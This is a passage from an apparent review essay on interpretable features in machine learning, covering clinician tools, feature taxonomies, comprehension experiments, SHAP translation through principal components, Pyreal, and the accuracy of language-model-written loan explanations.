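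In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital in China, who had an average of 17 years' experience, on a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. Its features included the standard deviation and the trend of vital signs during the operation. All six wanted to check the original records behind any feature that interested them, and one said finding these by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. They also wanted reference values, because they did not know what a normal trend looked like. The researchers calculated normal ranges from similar patients and linked each feature to the readings it came from.

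One clinician used the tool to examine the case of a two-month-old baby with a high predicted risk of heart complications. One feature that raised the risk was a high average level of lactate, a substance that builds up when the body is short of oxygen. He couldn't tell from the average when or why the lactate had risen. The original readings showed that it began to climb after 2 p.m. He suspected the heart-lung machine, which had taken over at about 3 p.m., but the lactate was already high at 3:11, so he concluded that the rise had started earlier. Then he noticed a sudden drop in the baby's pulse at about 2:30, recognised it as an emergency during the operation, and decided it was the likely cause.

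The tool also highlighted the parts of the pulse record that had most influenced the prediction. Most were from when the patient was on the heart-lung machine, and the clinician thought the model should have given more weight to the earlier drop. The records had helped him understand the patient, but the model's prediction was not necessarily based on the reasons he gave. The evidence that the tool is useful is fairly weak. It consists of two case studies and interviews, and all four clinicians who took part had helped design the tool.

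The clinicians' request for reference values complicates the usual objection to standardised features, because a standardised value also compares a patient with a group. The clinicians did not object to such comparisons as long as they could see who was in the group and what range was normal for it.

The satellite operators, who were looking for anomalies in sensor data, asked only for labels on the imputed values that had confused them.

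These preferences probably reflect what each group has to do next. An analyst must investigate particular domain names and a clinician must find the cause of a problem, so both need details that a summary leaves out. A course designer comparing thousands of students can't read every forum post, and screeners have only a few minutes per case. The experts who asked for records also knew how to read them, whereas the baby's parents would probably have learned little from a chart of lactate levels.

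### How well the taxonomy holds up

Zytek and colleagues describe their taxonomy as partial and invite others to revise it. They based it on their own five projects and used their own judgement to decide which features have which properties. Some of these decisions are debatable. In the car example, they classify "colour is blue" as not understandable, although most people could easily reason about it.

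They also deliberately left out properties that depend on what a feature is about, such as whether anyone can act on it. A rejected loan applicant may care about this more than about any property on the list, because she can pay off a debt but can't change her age. MIT's lecture on interpretable features highlights only four of the properties (readable, understandable, meaningful and abstract) and omits trackability, which mattered most to the analysts and clinicians.

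Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026), in *xMICD*, applied five of the taxonomy's properties to features made from patients' diagnosis codes. One widely used coding system has around 70,000 codes, so developers often sort them into disease groups or convert them into embeddings. Their method combines the two approaches. Each feature is named after a disease group, and its value depends on how closely the patient's diagnoses resemble that group. For each diagnosis, the closest group gets a 1, the most distant gets a 0, and the others fall in between. If a patient has several diagnoses, each group keeps its highest value. A patient whose only diagnosis is a broken forearm would therefore have a value above zero for nearly every disease group.

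The researchers rated the features themselves and did not test them on clinicians. They judged the features largely readable but warned that clinicians might take them too literally, a problem the taxonomy does not directly cover. A doctor who sees "respiratory failure: 0.6" may wrongly think she understands it, whereas she would know that she didn't understand "x12: 0.6".

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, tried to measure understanding with a questionnaire. They recruited 1,440 people online and asked each person about three of nine features used in medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol, credit score and personality score. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I know what this feature measures". The researchers used half of the participants' answers to find which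 statements people tended to answer in similar ways, then checked the result on the other half.

The answers formed two clusters, one about knowing what the feature is and how people measure it, and the other about whether it makes sense to use it for the prediction. These are close to the properties that Zytek and colleagues call understandable and meaningful. The clusters were correlated (0.48 for numerical features and 0.71 for categories), but a single overall measure fitted the answers much worse. This supports the distinction between knowing what a feature means and seeing why it matters, which the missing dates of birth illustrate.

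The questionnaire is an imperfect measure of understanding because it records what people believe they understand, which may be more than they do. It also mixes understanding with approval, since one statement is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". Someone who knows exactly why a lender uses postcodes, but objects to it, would get a low score. All nine features had ordinary or technical names, so the questionnaire has yet to be tried on logarithms or principal components.

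In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, the same team (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the scores could lead to better explanations. They collected about 30 understandability ratings for each feature in two datasets, one for predicting which telecoms customers would switch provider and one for predicting who smokes. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and highly rated. The second smoking model used age and weight where the first used a liver enzyme and creatinine. The two models were about equally accurate on both datasets.

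Sixty people then compared pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. The estimated chance of choosing the explanation with the more understandable features was 64.5% for the telecoms data and about 71.5% for the smoking data. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The more understandable features raised the average rating by only 1.03 points for telecoms and 0.08 for smoking, and neither difference was statistically significant. People may notice the advantage only when they see both versions together. Both groups reported their own impressions, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had understood the explanations correctly.

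## What happens when people are tested on models with unfamiliar features?

Testing people with questions they can get wrong, as schools do with reading comprehension, is more informative than asking them whether they understand something. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) used this approach for rules learned by a computer. They define a rule's comprehensibility for a given population as the average accuracy with which people in that population can apply the rule to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The same rule might therefore score highly among programmers and poorly among their customers.

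They also classify the terms in a rule by population. A term is *public* if it is part of the background knowledge of everyone in the population, and *private* otherwise. "Father" is public in almost every population, while the principal component q from the loan example is private for loan applicants. Under this strict definition, "credit limit" is private for all the lender's customers if even one of them doesn't know what it is.

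### Family relations with the names removed

Muggleton and colleagues work on inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples. The program sometimes shortens its rules by inventing a term, much as a developer might engineer a feature, and gives the term an arbitrary label. The researchers wanted to know whether these terms help people reading the rules.

One of their rules defines the relation "grandparent", which they labelled p. Using only "father" and "mother", the definition takes four lines:

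- p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)

With an invented term, p1, it takes three:

- p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
- p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
- p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

Here p1 means "parent", but the reader has to work that out. In another version, the researchers hid the familiar words too, so "father" became q1, "mother" became q2, and the people in the family tree had names like "aa" and "ab".

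The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language that uses rules of this kind. Each student worked on four relations (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor) and saw either familiar or anonymous names throughout. Two of the four definitions used the invented term. For each relation, the students answered seven questions, such as whether p held between Bill and Bob, and suggested a name for p.

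Students scored higher on average with familiar names for all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather", at about 1.6 questions out of seven. The invented term made no consistent difference. The researchers had expected it to help most with "great-grandparent", because it shortens that definition from eight lines to three, but they found only weak evidence of a benefit there, and only among students who saw anonymous names and answered the questions before trying to name the relation.

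The difference was clearer between students who could say what the relation was and those who could not. The table shows average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

| Relation | Named it correctly | Named it wrongly | Gave no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
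| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Guessing would score about 3, since five of the questions were true-or-false and two had four possible answers. Students who misidentified "ancestor" did no better than chance. The definition of "ancestor" is short but refers to itself, which makes it hard to follow mechanically. For the other relations, students who misidentified p still answered most of the questions correctly.

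The table doesn't prove that recognising a relation helps people apply it, since those who are good at logic are probably better at both. Asking students to name the relation before answering did not generally improve their scores.

The effect of anonymous names may have been modest because the students could often work out what the names meant. Most of those who saw q1 and q2 still described the relations in family terms, probably helped by the family tree in front of them. In a pilot study with 16 computer scientists at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly, and some wrote their own names for the terms on the question sheet before starting. A loan applicant has much less chance of working out what q stands for, because she has no word for it.

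### A rule that people could use but not discover

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine learning, under which a program must teach people what it has learned so that they perform better than they could by studying the data themselves. Muggleton and colleagues claim that a second experiment, with 43 students who knew Prolog, was the first to show a program meeting this standard.

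The researchers disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry. The students read about substances called aa, ab and so on, which took part in two reactions, q1 and q2. They also saw which pairs of substances had tested as "exothermic". The correct rule was the four-line definition of "grandparent" with the words changed. When 22 of the students were asked to find the rule themselves, 13 wrote down an attempt and one got it right.

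The other 21 students in this group then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After seeing the rule the program had learned, they averaged 5.24 on a similar set. Practice does not explain most of the improvement, because a separate group who saw the rule from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. The size of the improvement is a little misleading, though, because guessing would have scored higher than 1.76. Many students presumably chose "don't know" instead of guessing.

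The experiment shows that people can apply a rule whose terms mean very little to them. The students didn't know what kind of reaction q1 was, and didn't need to. Accuracy in applying a rule is a good test of whether people can simulate a model, but they may pass it without being able to say whether the rule is reasonable.

### The cost of a new concept

The invented term "parent" at least matched an idea the students already had. Two papers from a team at Harvard and Google, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), tested what happens when readers must learn a concept from scratch. Participants used rules about which foods or medicines to recommend to aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior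 knowledge, and each question was about a different alien.

Each explanation was a list of rules, for example that a calm alien should get dairy or vegetables. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a program might learn. They varied the length of the list, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of newly defined concepts. One concept in the 2018 study was "windy", which meant the alien was checking the news or coughing. A list could define a concept on its own line and use its name in later rules, or it could spell out "checking the news or coughing" each time.

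In the 2018 study, participants only had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the 2019 study, participants also had to make a recommendation themselves and say whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer. The table shows the estimated effect on response time, in seconds, for correct answers only.

| Change to the explanation | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
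|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules instead of defined separately | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Lage and colleagues summarise the 2019 results as about 20 extra seconds for new concepts and about 10 for longer explanations. This fits the table, since going from one concept to five would add about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten about 9. The ratio was different in the 2018 study, where by the same arithmetic the extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds and the extra concepts 18 to 34. Both studies show that new concepts slow people down, but they differ on whether concepts add more time than length.

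As the last row of the table shows, participants were faster when definitions were embedded in the rules, even though this made the rules longer. This surprised the researchers, who had expected separate definitions to save time by shortening the rules. In 2018, participants also tended to rate the embedded version as easier to follow. The researchers suggest that separate definitions may slow readers down by making them consult two lines instead of one. They also wonder whether the familiarity of the concept matters.

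The design of the 2019 study probably made definitions look worse than they would be in practice. Each defined concept appeared only twice in the rules, and participants had no further use for it after answering a single question about one alien. A loan officer who learned what "card use" meant could use the concept for years. The name "windy" probably also made one concept harder to learn, because the word already means something else.

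These results don't conflict with the finding that course designers wanted to see "participation" instead of a count of forum posts, because "participation" was already familiar to them. But the results do count against the common practice of making a model look simpler by combining several inputs into a named score and defining it in a footnote.

Neither study found that changing the explanation had much effect on accuracy. In the 2019 study, none of the changes had a statistically significant effect. In the medical version of the 2018 study, accuracy rose slightly with the number of new concepts, and the researchers speculate that harder material may make people concentrate. They had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a question difficult could take longer. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, the changes that slowed people down would cause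 mistakes instead.

The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Of the 900 people they recruited for the 2019 study, only 367 remained. Many of the others were probably rushing to get paid, but the filter would also remove people who tried and couldn't follow the rules. The finding that unfamiliar concepts slowed people down without making them less accurate therefore applies to people who had already shown they could do the task.

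### Clear models and black boxes

In the experiments so far, everyone could see the rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps at all in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear regression.

The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. None of the features needed explaining, and the two-feature model was about as easy to understand as a model can be. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square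 foot.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspect that some participants took the negative weight for a mistake.

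Being able to predict the model did not help participants use it better. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it, but those with the clear two-feature model stayed no closer to the prediction than those with the eight-feature black box.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

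This did not happen in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that writing down their own estimate first had made them look at it. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Participants who saw the weights did worse again if they got no warning, but seeing the weights made no significant difference among those who were warned.

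The researchers had themselves used the weights to find the error. They saw that the model put a high value on bathrooms, realised that it would fail on an apartment with too many of them, and designed the test accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped people who had time to study the model, even though it hindered participants who had twelve prices to estimate.

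The number of features may also matter only for some tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports an experiment that found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected how well people used it to pick the more accurate of two models.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people closer to the intended users, 168 who worked in schools and 168 in real estate. The school workers saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the real-estate workers saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one model of a kind usually considered interpretable, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. They had to predict the model's output for one case and identify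 the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

On average, participants did about equally well with both kinds of model, and rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many people misread the trees, assuming that the question at the top, or one at the bottom, must be about the most important feature, although the instructions indicated otherwise. The linear formula helped people identify the most important feature but did not help them predict the output for a particular student or house.

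Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable as interpretable models, which is stronger than their evidence supports. They found no difference, but they could have missed one, particularly because each person attempted each task only once per model. All the participants, including those with the black box, also received information about which features mattered most overall. They could complete the second task by consulting this information, without understanding anything else about the model. Some misread that task and named the feature that mattered most for the individual case.

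The experiment also left out the features most relevant here. The researchers removed postcodes, the most important features in the first versions of the housing models, partly because postcodes can stand in for race and partly because participants who didn't know the area couldn't have applied their expertise. Removing them was sensible for a fair test, but a lender or a tax office might well keep such a feature.

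### From test participants to loan applicants

More recent studies have tested explanations of credit decisions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) measured how accurately 316 people understood such explanations, including lists of feature importance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several types of explanation for loan decisions. Counterfactual explanations, which many researchers recommend for rejected applicants, generally lowered people's understanding of the information on the screen. Twelve participants called explanations in the form of rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasons. But these participants were comparing other people's applications, not trying to get their own approved.

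The participants were also unusual. Some were Osnabrück students who had taken a course in logic programming, and they are not typical borrowers. In *Explanation Navigator*, 81% of participants said they had at least some knowledge of AI, and two people said they had none. About 29% said they knew little or nothing about applying for credit, and an average over the whole sample might hide how they did. Individual differences can be large. When Rossberg and colleagues had people rate explanations of the smoking model, differences between raters accounted for about 80% of the variation that was not due to the type of explanation.

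People are poor judges of their own understanding, so most of the tests are better than ratings in one respect. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants rated their understanding on a five-point scale before a test, after it, and again after seeing their results. The average rose from 3.7 to 3.8, then fell to 3.5. Several people said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

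However, these results cover only the tasks tested, which are not the ones that applicants and judges face. An applicant wants to know what she could change. In the closest task, Lage and colleagues asked participants whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer over these questions than over making a recommendation, and got more of them wrong. That is discouraging, but unlike those participants, an applicant knows her own finances, has a strong reason to pay attention, and can spend an evening on the letter or ask a friend.

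A judge may have to decide whether the lender's reasons are legitimate, for example whether a feature is a disguised measure of race. No participant in these experiments had to make that kind of judgement. A judge can also spend days on a case and question expert witnesses, so we can learn little from response times in seconds about what she could eventually understand.

The larger gap is that none of these experiments varied the form of a feature the way feature engineering does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used ordinary features throughout. The alien studies used invented ones to remove the background knowledge that makes a real feature familiar. Muggleton and colleagues came closest by changing the names of features, but people can cope with a hidden name more easily than with a principal component.

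A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers could give one group of borrowers the loan model in terms of card use and income, a second group the standardised versions u and v, and a third group the mixtures p and q, then ask everyone how much paying off $600 would lower the risk of default. The third group would almost certainly do worst. The second group's results are harder to predict, especially if they also received the averages and standard deviations. Many published scoring models are closer to that case.

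## Can a decision be explained in other features than the model uses?

A lender whose model uses the principal components p and q can keep them in the model and still explain a decision to an applicant in terms of her card balance and income, because it has her original application. Zytek and colleagues recommend this approach. They point out that developers have plenty of software for turning records into model-ready features but much less for converting those features back.

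### Undoing the transformations

They illustrate the idea with data on a national forest in Colorado. Each record describes a plot of 30 by 30 metres, and the model predicts its type of forest cover. One plot looks like this:

| Before translation | In the explanation |
|---|---|
| Standardised elevation: 0.784 | Elevation: 3,179 metres |
| Elevation range: 2,525 to 3,192 metres | Elevation zone: subalpine |
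| Four true-or-false columns for wilderness areas | Wilderness area: Comanche Peak |
| Horizontal distance to water 450, vertical distance 56 | Distance to water: 453 |
| Shade readings at 9 a.m., noon and 3 p.m. | Light level: high |

For the standardised elevation and the wilderness area, the explanation only has to restore the original value. "Subalpine" comes from semantic binning, which uses ranges that people already have a word for. The explanation can also flag imputed values and link features to the raw records, as the satellite operators and clinicians asked.

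When an explanation is a feature attribution, converting a scaled feature back to its original units changes only the feature's label. The loan applicant's card use contributes +0.7 to her log-odds whether the lender writes "u = 1.0" or "card use: 50%". Combining features is riskier because their attributions can cancel. If the horizontal distance to water raised a prediction by 0.5 and the vertical distance lowered it by 0.5, the combined distance would get an attribution of zero, and a reader would conclude that distance to water made no difference.

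### Carrying weights back through principal components

The loan model has a weight of 0.141 on p and 0.849 on q. Since p is (u + v) / √2 and q is (u − v) / √2, the lender can recover the weights on card use and income:

weight on u = (0.141 + 0.849) / √2 = 0.70

weight on v = (0.141 − 0.849) / √2 = −0.50

These are the weights the model had before the developer introduced the components. The same arithmetic works for 400 features, and even if the developer keeps only a few components, because each component is a weighted sum of the original features.

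*Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) argues that it is hard to be precise about how an original feature affects the outcome, because the feature's contribution is spread over several components. This is too pessimistic for a linear model, where adding up the parts of the contribution gives the exact answer. The objection is stronger for a neural network. *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (2025) describes how to map explanations of such networks back to the original inputs, but notes that the result is only approximate for some explanation methods.

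The lender must convert the model's weights, rather than the finished attributions, back into terms of card use and income. This applicant's attributions are +0.02 for p and +1.08 for q. Putting these through the same formulas would give +0.78 for card use and −0.75 for income, as if her low income had made her a safer borrower. The correct figures are +0.7 and +0.4. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) tried a similar shortcut on simulated data in *Latent SHAP* and found that it performed very poorly.

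For some transformations, the weights can't be carried back to the original features. Suppose the model also included the product u × v, with a weight of 0.5. The product would lower this applicant's log-odds by 0.4, but there is no correct way to divide that amount between card use and income, because the effect of each depends on the other. With hashing, no calculation can recover separate weights for the bakery and the law firm in column 212, because the model never had them.

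Aggregates can't be reversed either. Bitton and colleagues designed their method for cases like these, in which a developer can calculate the readable features from the model's inputs but not the inputs from the readable features. The method uses the model's predictions for similar examples to estimate what it would predict for a given set of readable features. On the simulated data, where the correct explanations were known, the method's explanations had an average similarity to them of 0.93, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity fell when the researchers added noise to the readable features.

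### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP offers a way to divide credit when features interact. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a reward among players in a cooperative game. The features are the players and the prediction is the reward. Hwang and colleagues write the share of feature i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The formula gives a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when feature i is added to each possible set of the other features. This is the same as revealing the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the effect of revealing i.

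The loan model has two features, so they can be ordered in only two ways. For simplicity, we compare the applicant with one reference borrower whose u and v are both zero.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9% |
| Card use | 21.4% |
| Income | 16.8% |
| Card use and income | 28.9% |

Card use adds 9.5 percentage points if it comes first and 12.1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 10.8 points. Income adds 4.9 points if it comes first and 7.5 if it comes second, so its share is 6.2. The two shares add up to the 17-point difference between the applicant and the reference borrower. On the log-odds scale the order makes no difference, and the shares are 0.7 for card use and 0.4 for income.

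Several columns may describe one fact, like the four housing columns on a loan form. Developers often add up the columns' SHAP values to get a single number for housing, but the result can differ from the value calculated by treating housing as a single feature. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that the two results are the same if housing does not interact with the other features in the model and is statistically independent of them. They acknowledge that real data rarely meets these conditions. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, compared the two calculations for 5,000 people in census data, using a model with four features such as education and marital status. The ranking of the features differed in 10% of cases.

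A lender can avoid the problem by treating the columns as one player, as Jullum and colleagues recommend. They suggest the same for engineered features that come from one source. Their car insurance example sorts 23 features into three groups: personal information, track record and the car. An explanation with three numbers is easy to read, but a driver who learns that "personal information" raised her risk can't tell whether the reason was her job, her commute or her teenage children.

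*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes another solution, which is to treat the preprocessing and the model as a single function of the original record. SHAP then varies the applicant's housing as a single feature, so it never creates an impossible applicant with two kinds of housing. For the loan model, SHAP would vary card use and income, and p and q would appear only inside the calculation.

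### Pyreal

Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) released *Pyreal*, software that automates these translations. The developer lists the transformations that the model needs and those that would make the data easier to read. Pyreal then prepares the data, runs an explanation method such as SHAP, and reverses the transformations that made the features harder to understand. It sums the contributions of one-hot columns and assigns zero to features that the model ignores. If it can't reverse a transformation, such as some aggregates, it either skips that step or stops translating.

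For the California housing data, a standard SHAP chart might list a median income of 1.23, a latitude and a longitude. Pyreal's version gives the income as $34,231 and replaces the coordinates with the neighbourhood's name.

The researchers recruited 94 people online, 30 of whom had worked in real estate. Each participant saw ten charts of SHAP values, five about house prices and five about students' chances of passing a course. One set used Pyreal's features and the other used the model-ready features. Participants rated each chart's usefulness from 1 to 5.

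| Participants | Pyreal's features | Model-ready features |
|---|---|---|
| Little data expertise, no real-estate experience | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data expertise, no real-estate experience | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate experience (housing charts only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The translation helped the people it was meant for, but they gave it only a middling score. People with more data expertise rated it lower than the original. But when 20 new participants saw both versions side by side, those with little expertise chose Pyreal's version in 92% of comparisons, and those with more expertise chose it in about 75%. Rossberg and colleagues found a similar gap between direct comparisons and separate ratings.

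The comments are more informative than the scores. One participant asked what −0.58 bedrooms could mean. People with little data expertise questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments on Pyreal's charts, for example objecting that income influenced the price too much. They did so in only one comment on the model-ready charts, although the model was the same. This suggests that familiar features let people question the model's reasoning instead of puzzling over the chart. However, the study did not test whether people understood the charts, and some clearly did not. One participant with real-estate experience couldn't see why a house would have 190 bedrooms, not realizing that the figure was for a whole block.

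### The same model with a different explanation

A translation that changes feature values can also change the explanation. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then explained its prediction for one person twice. Using exact ages, they found that age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range. The model was the same, but the SHAP value of age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth.

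The researchers used two datasets for Virginia in 2018. One covered the income of 46,144 people, and the other recorded whether 25,524 people had public health insurance. In the experiments with retrained models, some features shifted by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking, and age often fell by three to five places if it had been a person's most important feature. A company could abuse such choices to make a sensitive feature look less important than it is.

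*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found much smaller changes in rank. Patel kept one model fixed, tried six ways of binning age and explained the predictions for 120 people under each one. In all six conditions, the SHAP value of age changed by more than random variation would explain, but the typical person's three most important features stayed the same. The two studies used different data and different kinds of model, so one large drop for one person may be weak evidence of how often such drops occur. Patel's results suggest that a list of the main reasons is more reliable than a statement of exactly how much each one counted.

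Patel also shows why the SHAP values change. For the version of SHAP used in that experiment, binning the ages is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a slightly different age, compared with other people whose ages have also changed. The explanation is accurate for that altered person rather than for the real applicant. A lender can avoid this by calculating SHAP values from the exact age and only then adding a label such as "under 30".

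### Counterfactuals in dollars

Counterfactual explanations are easier to express in familiar terms, because a counterfactual is another possible application. The lender can change an entry on the form, recalculate every feature and run the model again, without having to reverse any transformation. The EU's highest court has mentioned this type of explanation as a possible way to inform people about automated decisions.

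In the loan example, the lender could write, "If your card balance were $900 instead of $1,500, your predicted probability of default would be about 17% instead of 29%." Lowering that one balance would change both p and q.

Searching for counterfactuals among the model's features can therefore produce strange advice. A program might find that lowering q by 0.707 while keeping p fixed would reduce the probability to about 18%. In dollars, this means paying off $300 and raising her monthly income to about $2,570. The advice is correct, but she would probably find it easier to pay off $600. In a larger model, a program that changed features one at a time might suggest reducing her card use while leaving her total debt the same, even though paying off the card would reduce both.

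A letter that uses only familiar features can still mislead if it leaves out timing. If the model used her average card use over the past 12 months, paying off $600 today would lower that average from 50% to only about 48% after one month, and her probability of default to about 28%. She would have to keep the balance low for a year to reach 17%.

A counterfactual is also an incomplete explanation. Doubling her income would lower her predicted risk by about as much as paying off $600, so the lender has to choose which option to mention. She can't learn from either option whether it is reasonable for the model to count income at all. There is little evidence on how much the translation helps people use counterfactuals, since the evaluation of Pyreal tested only charts of SHAP values.

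### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a table of SHAP values into a letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example about a German loan applicant. The letter says that the requested repayment period of 48 months counted against the application, and that the average among approved applicants was about 18 months. That average is the kind of reference value that the clinicians in an earlier project had wanted.

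*NEURON* (2026) reports that clinical explanations written by a language model scored 0.793 on a measure of "sensemaking", compared with 0.270 for raw SHAP values. The explanations covered features that accounted for about 94% of the total SHAP values. But an explanation that is easy to follow can still be wrong. *How good is my story?* (2024) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to a user) from its faithfulness to the model.

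Van den Bulck and colleagues tested faithfulness on four datasets covering credit, employment and education. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset and asked five language models to explain the three features with the largest SHAP values. They then checked whether each text correctly stated the features' values, the direction of their effects and their order of importance.

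| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal, which the researchers call a plausible falsehood. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. When all three features were favourable, two of the models invented problems, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class.

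In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, the errors affected women more than men. Having one to five years of experience was favourable, but GPT-4o mini usually described it as unfavourable. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men.

These language models went wrong most often when the prediction model did something surprising, which is when a faithful explanation matters most. In the pneumonia project, a language model might have "corrected" the rule about asthma so that asthma raised the risk, and nobody would have noticed anything odd.

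More expensive models made fewer mistakes, and newer ones may do better still. Automatic checks can also help. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's value, direction and rank from the finished text, then reports any mismatch with the SHAP table. Such checks also make mistakes. *Explingo* (2024) used GPT-4o to write and grade explanations for less than half a cent each, and found that words such as "larger" could cause grading errors. A text that matches the table will also repeat any fault in the SHAP values. When a letter only has to mention card use and income, a fixed template with blanks for the numbers would be safer.

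### What a translation can hide

Zytek and colleagues warn that explaining a decision in features other than the model-ready ones may make the explanation less faithful to the model. The loss depends on how the explanation is translated. Unscaling a feature or converting linear weights back to the original features loses no faithfulness and gives the applicant an explanation she can use. Summing SHAP values may rank the features in the wrong order, and translating with a language model may reverse the direction of an effect.

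Even an exact translation can mislead. SHAP could treat the whole calculation as one function and report that working at a bakery had raised an applicant's log-odds by 0.3. This would be true, but she would naturally conclude that bakery workers had often defaulted. If the bakery shares its column with a law firm, the number might come almost entirely from the lawyers. A letter that gave her postcode as a reason would also obscure that the model uses the default rate of other borrowers who live there. This engineered feature, if the lender explains it, is more informative than the postcode and gives her a better basis for an objection.

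An auditor looking for such problems needs the model-ready features. A lender that published only a translation of them would make its model easier to read but harder to check.

Translation also doesn't help with features that seem irrelevant, like the missing dates of birth in the child-welfare model. The developer would have to justify such a feature or remove it.

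## Can the model itself be built from features its audience knows?

A lender that trains its model on familiar features doesn't have to translate them for its audience. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, recently rebuilt its consumer score this way. Banks, phone companies and online shops consult SCHUFA before they agree to a contract. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the national federation of consumer organisations (vzbv).

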